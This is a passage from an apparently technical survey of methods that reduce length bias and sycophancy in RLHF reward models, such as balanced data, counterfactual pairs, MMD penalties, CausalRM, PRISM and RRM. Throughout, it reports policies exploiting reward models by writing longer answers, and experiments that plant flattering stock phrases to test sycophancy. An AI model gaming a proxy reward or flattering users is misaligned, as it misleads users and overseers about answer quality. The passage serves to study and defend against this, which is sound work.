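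The researchers grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide. If reward rose only because answers got longer, answers within a bucket should score no better after training than before. They averaged the gains within buckets, weighted by the number of answers in each, and divided the result by the total gain in reward. By this measure, improvement at a given length accounted for 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from the shift towards longer answers.

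The WebGPT figure is the least reliable because average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, so few length buckets contained many answers from both before and after training. When a stronger KL penalty kept the average to 120 tokens, the share was still only 15% of the gain. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit before training, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

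These percentages also divide up the proxy reward, and a biased reward model gives credit for length whether or not the longer answer is better. Another experiment dropped the learned reward model altogether. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length $L$:

$$R^{*}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models of 2023, then compared each policy with its starting model. The table gives win rates, along with those for a baseline that samples eight answers from the starting model and keeps the longest:

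| Setting | PPO with learned reward | PPO with length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned ones. The annotators may share the length bias, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers did far worse than the length-only policy's answers, despite being longer on average. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to learn to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Rewarding length under a KL penalty therefore seems to have improved the content too, at least as these annotators judged it.

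Singhal and colleagues also tried to limit length by changing PPO. They raised the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a length penalty and left long answers out of the updates. Some of these runs failed to learn. In all the others, answers still grew longer than the starting model's, which led the researchers to suspect the reward model and its training data.

### What balancing did to three reward models

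Singhal and colleagues measured length bias by sampling eight answers to each prompt, calculating the correlation between score and length within each set, and averaging the correlations. Unlike ODIN's correlation, their measure compares answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Longer answer chosen | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, balanced | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
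| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the length bias and nearly all of the accuracy. The reward model had apparently learned little besides length from these comparisons. On Stack, the balanced reward model still judged 62% of pairs correctly with almost no correlation with length, so it must have learned something else about the answers. The test pairs presumably kept their original imbalance, so part of each fall in accuracy would come from the model no longer using length, which still helped predict the winners.

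Losing training data may have contributed, but it probably wasn't the main cause on WebGPT. The longer answer was chosen in 55.7% of pairs there, so balancing could have kept up to 89% of the data, compared with 81% on Stack and 74% on RLCD. The narrow bins would have reduced these shares somewhat.

The slight imbalance on WebGPT went with a surprisingly high correlation of 0.72. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs and tracked the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores on every training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, meaning the reward model never learned to tell those answers apart. When the gap was large, the reward model had usually favoured the longer answer, whether or not the rater had chosen it. Length was an easy pattern to learn in otherwise difficult data, and balancing removes that pattern without making the others easier to learn.

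RLCD had the largest imbalance, yet balancing hardly changed its correlation. Singhal and colleagues say only that the bias there may be harder to eliminate. The reward model may have learned to reward helpful detail, which still separates winners from losers in balanced pairs and also makes a policy's new answers longer. Balancing the training data so that length doesn't predict the winner can't remove the correlation between length and other qualities the model learns to reward.

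The policies trained with the balanced reward models had results that were just as mixed. They did better than ordinary PPO on Stack and worse on RLCD. Adding mismatched pairs, in which the rejected answer belongs to a different prompt, lowered the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, even though this method doesn't target length.

### Generating counterfactual pairs

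Balancing can only select from existing comparisons, in which the longer answer usually contains more content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead generate the missing comparisons. They treat content and length as two causes of an answer and ask how the score would change if only one of them were different.

The method starts with 50,000 pairs from RLHFlow in which the chosen answer is clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then writes two kinds of variant for each answer. A content-fixed variant changes the length but is meant to keep the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler, repeating or pruning sentences, or paraphrasing. A length-fixed variant changes the meaning, for example by replacing a fact or removing a detail, but stays in the same one of five length bands as the original answer.

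The content-fixed variants show which preferences depend on length. Suppose a reward model scores a 300-word answer $A$ above a 150-word answer $B$. GPT-4o-mini shortens $A$ to about 150 words, giving $A'$. If the reward model now scores $B$ above $A'$, the comparison has flipped. Kim and colleagues test several variants of both answers and call the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flip. They found this in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%.

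One method adds two kinds of comparison to the training data for each length-biased pair. In one, $B$ beats $A'$, a shortened version of $A$. In the other, $A$ beats $A''$, a variant of $A$ with the same length but worse content. This produces 412,286 training pairs from the original 50,000, whereas balancing would have left fewer than 50,000.

The method depends on GPT-4o-mini changing length without changing content. If the extra 150 words in $A$ include a necessary step, no 150-word version has the same content, and $A'$ may lose to $B$ on merit. The flip would then look like length bias even though missing content caused it. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to filter out variants that changed the wrong thing, but it rejected less than 1% of the content-fixed pairs and about 1% of the length-fixed ones. Either GPT-4o-mini is very reliable at this task or the classifier is lenient.

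Another weakness is that Kim and colleagues discard the original preference labels and rescore every pair with a reference reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model. When a flip occurs, the label that $B$ beats $A'$ therefore comes from this model's scores at equal length. The discarded labels had favoured the longer answer in every sampled pair, presumably sometimes for good reason.

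Both answers in each new training pair have about the same length. Training a reward model only on such pairs gives it no signal that longer answers are better. But if the model already rewards length, the bonus is nearly the same for both answers and cancels in the loss, so training does little to reduce the bias directly. Results from Kim and colleagues fit this explanation but don't prove it. They tested an existing 3B reward model with a strong length bias on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The model scored the shorter answer higher 24.9% of the time. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, left this at 24.8%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 49.3%.

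The shorter answer is the correct choice in all these comparisons, and 49.3% is about what random guessing would achieve. The same fully fine-tuned model scored between 49% and 53% in each of the four categories of the first RewardBench, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy fell from 72% to 49% on ordinary chat and rose from 33% to 53% on safety. Kim and colleagues describe this as more balanced performance, but a reward model that had lost its length bias and gained little ability to recognise quality would also score this way. Even so, the policy they trained with it scored better on AlpacaEval than the one they trained with the original reward model.

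Comparisons between an answer and an edited version of it may also fit the Bradley-Terry model poorly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) derives a condition under which preference data fit that model, which requires a form of independence between the chosen and rejected answers. Making one answer by editing the other can strongly violate this condition. About half of Kim and colleagues' training pairs are made this way, since $A''$ is an edit of $A$. It is uncertain how this affects the scores, and the independence condition is difficult to test on text.

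### Putting the length requirement in the prompt

Balancing and counterfactual pairs both try to make length irrelevant. An alternative is to make its role explicit by stating a length limit in the prompt. Suppose a 300-word answer beat a 120-word one. If the prompt had also asked for at most 150 words, the shorter answer should have won. When the training data includes both versions, length alone no longer predicts the winner, and a reward model has to use the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trained a policy with DPO on length-instructed data of this general kind.

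Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, hold the answer fixed and compare two prompts. One is the original prompt $x$, and the other, $x'$, adds a length requirement. Their response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model applies the usual formula to the two prompts:

$$P(x' \text{ preferred to } x \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x',y)-r(x,y)\big)$$

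A 300-word answer should score lower under a prompt that asks for at most 150 words than under the same prompt without a limit. The training data also needs prompts with length requirements that the answer meets. Otherwise the reward model could learn to give low scores whenever a prompt mentions length.

This construction needs no rewritten answers, so it avoids the problem of changing length without changing content. A program can check whether an answer meets a length requirement by counting its words. Comparing the same answer under two prompts also cancels any reward for length itself. If the score is $q(x,y) + w\,\mathrm{len}(y)$, the second term is the same under both prompts, so the difference in scores is $q(x',y)-q(x,y)$.

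But because the term cancels, these comparisons don't directly reduce $w$. They also can't establish which of two answers is better, so the reward model still has to learn quality from comparisons between different answers, where length may still correlate with winning. The bias will fall only if training on explicit requirements also helps the reward model separate length from quality in those comparisons. Cai and colleagues apply the approach to both reward models and DPO, and report that it reduces length bias and improves how well models follow length instructions across several base models and datasets.

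The two results matter in different situations. Obeying a stated length limit is useful when a user gives one, but many prompts don't specify a length. For those prompts, the reward model must either infer a suitable length or ignore length, and explicit length requirements provide no labels for training it to do either.

Any fix to the data may need repeating if the policy later generates its own training pairs. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, studied training in rounds, where the policy writes new answers, a model picks the winners and the policy learns from them. They used GPT-4o to infer which features, such as conciseness, tone or informativeness, determined each preference. With existing methods, the mix of features moved further from the original mix over successive rounds. Their remedy assigns features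 to new prompts in the original proportions and writes them into the system prompt. They report that this also reduced length bias, although they hadn't designed it to.

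## Causal regularisation of the reward

Causal regularisation adds a penalty to the reward model's loss and leaves the preference data unchanged. The penalty is designed to be zero if length does not affect the reward. Unlike counterfactual pairs, this method does not need a language model that can change an answer's length without changing its content. However, the right penalty depends on why length is associated with the raters' choices, and the designer has to assume the reason.

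### What counterfactual invariance requires

The underlying idea comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, who studied text classifiers before RLHF was common. Let $Z$ be a property that shouldn't matter, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and nothing else had been different. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

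$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For length, this means that a reward model would have given an answer the same score if its author had written 300 words instead of 150. The requirement applies to every answer, so it is much stricter than a low correlation between length and score across a dataset.

Nobody can directly check whether the reward would stay the same if only an answer's length changed, because each answer exists at only one length. Some counterfactuals are easy to produce, such as a restaurant review with "Mexican" replaced by "Indian". But *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into its counterfactual of length 50.

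Veitch and colleagues divide a text into a part unaffected by $Z$, a part that is affected by $Z$ and influences the label, and a part that is affected by $Z$ but does not influence the label. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the first part. If $Z$ is length, it must ignore padding, but also a worked example that a longer answer had room for. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor need not have the best worst-case performance, because it ignores information affected by $Z$ even when that information would help in every setting. Counterfactual invariance is therefore a sensible goal for triple spaces between words, but a questionable one for a partly informative property like length.

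### Which independence to penalise

Although the counterfactuals are missing, a causal diagram can imply a condition that is testable without them. If the diagram implies that the part of the text unaffected by $Z$ is statistically independent of $Z$, then a score that uses only that part must also be independent of $Z$. A designer can measure any departure from independence in ordinary data and penalise it.

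Veitch and colleagues show that the form of independence depends on the causal diagram. If the text causes the label (as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful) and an unobserved common cause links $Z$ to the label, an invariant score is independent of $Z$ overall. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion determines what they write, an invariant score is independent of $Z$ only among texts with the same label. The same conditional independence applies when the text causes the label but $Z$ and the label are associated because of how the data were selected, provided the association is purely spurious.

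The choice matters for preference data. Take 400 answers, half of them good and half short, with quality unrelated to length. Raters choose half of the answers, but they are biased towards long ones:

| Answers | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good, short | 50 | 50 |
| Good, long | 80 | 20 |
| Poor, short | 20 | 80 |
| Poor, long | 50 | 50 |

A perfect reward, which scored good answers 1 and poor ones 0, would average 0.5 on both short and long answers, so an unconditional penalty would not change it. But among the chosen answers, 71% of the short ones are good and only 62% of the long ones are, because some long answers were chosen for their length. A conditional penalty compares short and long answers separately within the chosen and rejected groups, so it would push the reward model away from the perfect reward.

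Now suppose someone adds a stock phrase to 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones after the labels are known. If there are equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, 80% of the answers with the phrase are correct and 20% of those without it. A perfect reward would be higher on average for answers with the phrase, so the unconditional penalty would distort it. The conditional penalty would not, because all the chosen answers are correct whether or not they have the phrase.

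Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify text. In one experiment, they predicted review scores after altering the words "the" and "a" so that they carried information about a random $Z$. The reviewer's opinion causes the text here, so the conditional penalty is the correct one. Reversing the alteration changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases with the conditional penalty. The best result with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, achieved only at a strength that reduced accuracy. In another experiment where the conditional penalty was correct, the unconditional penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

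### The causal reward model step by step

In Wang and colleagues' diagram, a prompt and its answer, together called $T$, determine the true reward, which influences the rater's choice. Length, or another spurious factor $Z$, also influences the choice directly. This is the case of biased raters described above, and it leads to the unconditional independence condition $f(T) \perp Z$.

To measure departures from independence, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It searches a large family of functions for the one whose average differs most between the two. With a kernel $k$, which measures how similar two values are, the squared distance is

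$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

where $a, a'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $b, b'$ from $Q$. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

Suppose one length bin holds short answers with scores of 0 and 1, and another holds long answers with scores of 1 and 2. The kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$ gives a similarity of 1 for equal scores, 0.61 for scores one apart and 0.14 for scores two apart. The average similarity is 0.803 within each bin and 0.587 between them, so the squared MMD is $0.803 + 0.803 - 2 \times 0.587$, or about 0.43. If the reward model lowered both long answers' scores by 1, the penalty would fall to zero.

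Length takes many values, so Wang and colleagues sort answers into $M$ bins and add up the distances between all pairs of bins:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. The paper also describes applying the penalty to the network's internal representation of the answer, which would be a stronger constraint, but the final objective uses the reward itself.

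The length experiments used 10, 20 and 30 bins, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 100. In the two-bin example, $\lambda = 0.1$ would add 0.04 to the preference loss and $\lambda = 100$ would add 43, compared with a loss of 0.69 when the model gives both answers equal probability. The number of bins also changes the strength of the penalty, because 10 bins form 45 distinct pairs and 30 bins form 435. More bins also make the estimates noisier, because each bin has fewer answers. A batch of 128 comparisons has 256 answers, or eight or nine per bin if they spread evenly over 30 bins.

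Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty to chosen and rejected responses separately. Their diagram does not imply this version, and they justify it by saying that what usually matters in practice is whether the model can generate the chosen responses.

### Experiments on four biases

All four experiments started from the Llama-3 8B base model and used PPO to train policies against the resulting reward models.

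To test for sycophancy, Wang and colleagues took 1,727 examples in which the user proposes an answer but is unsure of it. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected one otherwise. After training, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. The conditional penalty's advantage fits the theory, since the placement of the phrase depended on the label.

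It is harder to say how much the policies changed, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If every response contained the phrase with the same probability, independently of the others, 19.78% would mean the policy used it in about 97% of responses, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary policy. Real rates presumably varied between prompts, so the drop may have been much larger, but we can't tell from the reported measure. The experiment also tests for a stock phrase more than for flattery, because the user's proposed answer in the prompt template is correct, which makes "Yes, you are right." true.

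The length experiment used Alpaca data and compared 60 policies from the conditional version with 56 from the ordinary reward model, whose settings included several length-penalty strengths. Both causal versions had better win scores against the starting model than the ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Wang and colleagues also ranked 50 answers to each prompt by reward and averaged the lengths at each rank. Reward models with larger $\lambda$ ranked shorter answers higher. This evidence is useful because it compares answers to the same prompt, but shorter answers at the top could mean either less bias or overcorrection, since a reward that ignored length would not prefer short answers either.

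Concept bias is a tendency to classify a review as positive or negative because of its subject. Wang and colleagues filtered reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon so that all the positive ones involved a particular concept, such as food. Each prompt asked for a review's sentiment, and the two answers were "positive" and "negative". In the table, bias is above zero if the policy leans towards "positive" when the concept appears, and accuracy covers only reviews without the concept.

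| Concept | Bias, ordinary | Bias, conditional | Bias, unconditional | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, conditional | Accuracy, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (Yelp) | 18.9 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 59.3% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Acting (IMDB) | −20.9 | −7.7 | −13.2 | 75.5% | 54.8% | 89.5% |
| Comedy (IMDB) | 20.1 | 8.0 | 12.4 | 69.9% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Colour (Amazon) | 15.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 63.9% | 84.6% | 62.6% |

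The conditional penalty had excellent results on Yelp and good ones on Amazon. On IMDB it lowered accuracy for all three concepts, with the largest drop, 21 points, for acting. Its low bias figures on IMDB are weak evidence of success because accuracy was only 55% to 58%, and a policy that guessed at random would have no concept bias. The unconditional version reduced bias less on IMDB but raised average accuracy there from about 74% to 88%.

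Penalty strength may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues used a conditional $\lambda$ of 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on the other two datasets. They leave the trade-off between the versions to future work, so a designer has little basis for choosing one in advance. The results may also not apply to length, because the concept is in the review, which is part of the prompt and so shared by both answers in a pair, whereas length differs between the answers.

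In the discrimination experiment, they kept 35,567 examples from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data that mentioned demographic groups, and sorted them into 60 bins by age, gender and race. They then tested the policies on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how much demographic attributes affected the decisions. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Nearly all the improvement came from questions that implied race and gender through a name. On those questions, however, the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. Overall quality changed little when GPT-4o compared responses to 1,000 general prompts.

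### Why independence does not guarantee invariance

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is "merely a necessary condition" for counterfactual invariance. If the diagram is right, an invariant reward must satisfy independence, but a reward can satisfy independence without being invariant.

A reward model might score long answers to technical questions +1 and short ones −1, and do the opposite for casual questions. If all four combinations of question type and answer length are equally common, half the short answers score +1 and half score −1, and the same is true of the long answers. The score distributions for short and long answers are then identical, so the MMD is zero. Yet changing any answer from short to long, or from long to short, would move its score by 2. A policy trained on this reward would learn to give long answers to technical questions and short answers to casual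 ones, whether or not that made the answers better.

Veitch and colleagues give two general reasons for the gap between independence and invariance. Independence describes a whole distribution, whereas invariance applies to individual texts. Independence can also hold by accident if some values of $Z$ never occur in the data, or if the diagram omits a common cause of $Z$ and the text. They describe the gap as a fundamental restriction of observational data. In their experiments, the matching penalty reduced sensitivity to altered text, but they could verify this only because the alterations were simple enough for a program to make.

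The penalty can also remove more information than necessary. It assumes that the part of an answer unaffected by length is statistically independent of length in the data. This assumption fails if the preference pairs come from several models and the stronger ones write answers that are both longer and more often correct. A reward that measured only correctness would then score long answers higher on average, and the penalty would penalise this difference as if it were bias. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method.

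### CausalRM: splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without a measurement of the spurious factor. Their method, CausalRM, compresses the network's representation $h$ of a prompt and answer into two sets of random variables. The 128 "causal" variables $z^c$ are meant to contain what determines preference, and the 512 "non-causal" variables $z^{nc}$ are meant to contain everything else. Only $z^c$ feeds the output that computes the reward. The training objective is

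$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each set of variables can hold, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ penalises errors in reconstructing $h$ from the two sets together. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary, a small extra output trained to predict the raters' choices from $z^{nc}$. Training adjusts the adversary to lower this loss and the rest of the network to raise it, which removes information about preferences from $z^{nc}$.

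This objective does not specify which properties are spurious. If length or a stock phrase helps predict the raters' choices, the adversary pushes it out of $z^{nc}$ just as it would push out correctness. Only the limit on $z^c$ discourages the model from using it in $z^c$, and that limit applies to useful information too. Yang and colleagues' proof that the causal factor is recoverable requires data from several environments in which the spurious factors vary, and a representation whose distribution stays the same across those environments. Their training algorithm uses a single preference dataset and does not enforce the second condition.

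The test results are nevertheless good. To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and calculated the average reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the MMD penalty, both trained with length as the named bias. Removing the adversary from CausalRM raised the figure to 0.13. Every solution in the test was correct, so differences in correctness can't explain these numbers. But the groups combine solutions to different problems, so the test doesn't measure how lengthening a given solution would change its score. The baseline reward models also scored longer solutions lower, which is the reverse of the usual bias.

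For the sycophancy test, Yang and colleagues again used a stock phrase, adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test data, chosen and rejected answers were equally likely to have it. The ordinary reward model was right on 59.2% of the test pairs, 11.4 points lower than when trained without the phrase. CausalRM scored 70.6%, down 1.7 points from its own score without the phrase. ODIN and the MMD penalty, which were set up to target the phrase, scored 66.7% and 67.1%.

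This is surprising for a method that had no information about which feature was artificial. The information limits seem to matter a lot, since accuracy fell to 46.0% without the two KL terms and to 67.3% without the adversary. One possible explanation is that the limits favour patterns that span many parts of an answer rather than a single fixed phrase. If so, the method might do worse on a bias that is more entangled with content.

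Yang and colleagues also ran a test with real counterfactuals, which are easy to make when the property of interest is the final answer to a mathematics problem. They replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1% of cases and the ordinary reward model in 65.0%. When they made the opposite change, CausalRM raised its score in 86.6% of cases and the ordinary model in 63.7%. So CausalRM's lower sensitivity to length was not the result of a general loss of sensitivity. Yang and colleagues did not run a similar test in which only the length of a solution changed.

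### Penalising several biases at once

PRISM, from Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, returns to measured properties but uses several of them. A program computes length and lexical diversity, the share of distinct words in an answer. GPT-4o rates other attributes from 0 to 10, including sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The loss has two additions:

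$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\lambda_1 K\big)\big] + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the $j$-th measured property and $\rho$ is its correlation with the reward within a batch. $K$ measures how similar the two answers are on the measured properties, with a maximum of 1 when the values are identical. Subtracting $K$ makes the reward model score two answers slightly further apart when their measured properties don't distinguish them.

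Ye and colleagues derive $K$ from a theory of kernels that stay the same under transformations such as lengthening an answer. Its effect in practice must be small, because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1 during training, so the term changes the score gap by at most 0.1. $K$ also has the same value whichever answer is longer, so it doesn't directly oppose a preference for length. The correlation term does, and it is close to ODIN's penalty applied to several properties. Including helpfulness among them is odd, because a reward model for an assistant ought to correlate with helpfulness.

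PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an earlier reward model with the same Llama-3 8B base. On RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and differences in style, PRISM's average accuracy was 71.0%, slightly above the best baseline's 70.1%. Its rewards on that benchmark had close to zero correlation with length, tone and sycophancy.

The detailed RM-Bench results are less reassuring. PRISM was right on 90.6% of easy pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, but on only 46.9% of hard pairs, where the wrong answer does. The gap was much smaller for the baseline URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which scored 84.0% and 53.0%. As with ODIN, the correlation was near zero across many answers even though there was a strong preference within pairs.

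*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes another method, DIR, which penalises mutual information. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and is zero only if the two are independent. DIR is meant to make the predicted preference informative about the answers' content but uninformative about a labelled bias attribute $b$. Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so DIR minimises an estimated upper bound on it, using an extra output that relates the network's representation to $b$. If the representation contained no information about $b$, the score couldn't either, because the network computes the score from the representation alone.

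### How these penalties differ from ODIN's

ODIN's correlation penalty can miss a reward that rises with length and then falls. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 words score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation between length and score is zero. With one bin per length and the kernel used earlier, the squared MMD between the middle bin and either of the others is 0.79. Mutual information would also be above zero.

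A penalty that detects more kinds of dependence on length can also remove differences that should stay. Suppose two short answers both score 1, while two long answers score 0 and 2 because one contains a serious mistake and the other is excellent. The average scores are equal and the correlation between length and score is zero, but the squared MMD is 0.35. An MMD penalty would push the reward model to treat long answers as no more variable in quality than short ones.

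Binning also has a weakness, because the MMD penalty doesn't measure how the reward varies with length inside a bin. If one bin covers 200 to 300 words, the reward can rise steadily across that range without being penalised.

The MMD penalty also shares ODIN's problem of pooling answers to different prompts. In the ODIN example, one prompt had two short answers and another had two long ones. For each prompt, the longer answer scored 1.5 and the shorter one 1.0. If the short pair falls in one bin and the long pair in another, both bins contain the scores 1.0 and 1.5, so the MMD is zero even though the longer answer wins every comparison. DIR defines its objective on the predicted winner of a pair, so it could avoid this problem if $b$ recorded which answer was longer.

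ODIN, PRISM, DIR and the causal reward model all need a measurement of the bias for every training answer. For sycophancy, these experiments used the presence of a stock phrase or another model's rating as the measurement, and penalising either one may not reduce flattery that it fails to detect.

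## Methods that do not name the bias in advance

Unlike ODIN and similar penalties, some newer methods don't need a list of biases, but they rely on other assumptions. Lamparth and colleagues argue that identifying what causes a preference requires assumptions that preference data can't supply. A method may assume that a rule correctly separates the properties that depend on the prompt from those that don't, that a language model can identify what makes an answer good, or that several reward models won't all make the same error.

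### RRM: pairing prompts with the wrong answers

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (robust reward model), assume that raters respond both to how well an answer serves the prompt and to "artifacts", which depend on the answers alone. Length, bold type and stock phrases are artifacts because a reader can spot them without seeing the prompt. RRM pairs prompts with answers written for other prompts to add comparisons in which artifacts don't help predict the label.

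Suppose the training data contain these two comparisons:

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | $W_1$: 200 words, bold headings | $L_1$: 80 words, plain |
| How do I boil an egg? | $W_2$: 150 words, bold headings | $L_2$: 60 words, plain |

A reward model could get both original comparisons right by choosing the longer answer or the one with bold headings. RRM pairs $L_1$ with $W_2$ under the sky prompt. It labels $L_1$ the winner because only $L_1$ is about the sky, although $L_1$ is shorter, plain and lost its original comparison. RRM also pairs $W_2$ with $L_2$ under the sky prompt. It labels this pair a tie because neither answers the question, even though $W_2$ is longer and has bold headings.

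For each original comparison, Liu and colleagues add both answers from each of two other prompts. The two original answers each beat the four added ones, which are irrelevant to the prompt, and the added answers tie with one another. This makes 14 new comparisons, eight with a winner and six ties. If every chosen answer in the original data began with a stock phrase and no rejected answer did, four of the eight comparisons with a winner would have the phrase in only one answer. The answer with the phrase would win two of these and lose two. The same holds for any other property of the answer, so nobody has to name the property in advance.

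However, a reward model could fit every added label and still keep its whole length bias. It could give zero to all irrelevant answers and a high score to all relevant ones, with a bonus for length among the relevant ones. None of the added pairs compares two relevant answers, so none would contradict this bonus. Liu and colleagues give a short proof that training on the augmented data removes the causal link from artifacts to preferences, but the original comparisons remain in the training set and still favour longer answers. RRM therefore also relies on the network learning to drop a preference for length more easily than it learns to restrict that preference to relevant answers.

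### What RRM improved

Liu and colleagues started from about 700,000 comparisons and the open model Gemma-2-9b-it. Their reward model reads a prompt with both answers and estimates the chance that the first one wins, instead of scoring each answer separately. They ran an ordinary version of this model on a random half of the pairs they had added to the data, and kept those where its estimate was wrong by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million comparisons, about 29% of them from the original data.

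Policies were trained with DPO on pairs made up of the best and worst of five Gemma answers to each prompt, as chosen by the reward model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.46% with the ordinary reward model to 52.49% with RRM, while average length fell from 2,416 characters to 1,723. The raw win rate rose only from 41.07% to 43.31%, so most of the 19-point gain depends on the adjustment for length. This is still a real improvement, because the answers were 29% shorter and won slightly more often under a judge that tends to favour length.

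Best-of-N sampling gave a similar result. Choosing from 64 answers instead of 8 raised the length-controlled rate by 3.7 points with the ordinary reward model and by 15.1 points with RRM, from 47.68% to 62.82%. The answers chosen with RRM still averaged 1,770 characters.

The ties contributed little. Without them, the DPO policy's length-controlled rate was 51.73%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, was slightly higher. Most of the benefit must have come from the pairs with one relevant answer or from the extra training due to the larger dataset.

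Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers before training. They then added the same phrase to a random share of new answers and ran best-of-N. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. This is good evidence that the method can weaken a bias without a designer specifying it, though a fixed phrase at the start of an answer is about the simplest case.

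On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, with a 14-point gain on difficult chat comparisons, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect mathematics and code less, which would explain a lack of improvement in reasoning but not a decline. The decline may have occurred because a wrong solution to a mathematics problem wins all its added comparisons, just as a correct one does. These comparisons train the reward model to recognise relevance and make up a large part of the training data.

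A later replication suggests the loss on reasoning isn't inevitable. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained RRM from the same Gemma model on UltraFeedback, a smaller dataset of about 60,000 comparisons. Reasoning accuracy rose slightly, from 85.9% to 87.3%. But the DPO policy trained with RRM wrote longer answers than the one trained with the ordinary reward model (3,774 characters against 3,572), and its length-controlled win rate was only 3.8 points higher. The large fall in length that Liu and colleagues found may therefore depend on the training data.

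### Biases that depend on the prompt

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. Is that right?" One answer agrees and the other says the capital is Canberra. A rater who likes agreement, or doesn't know the answer, picks the first.

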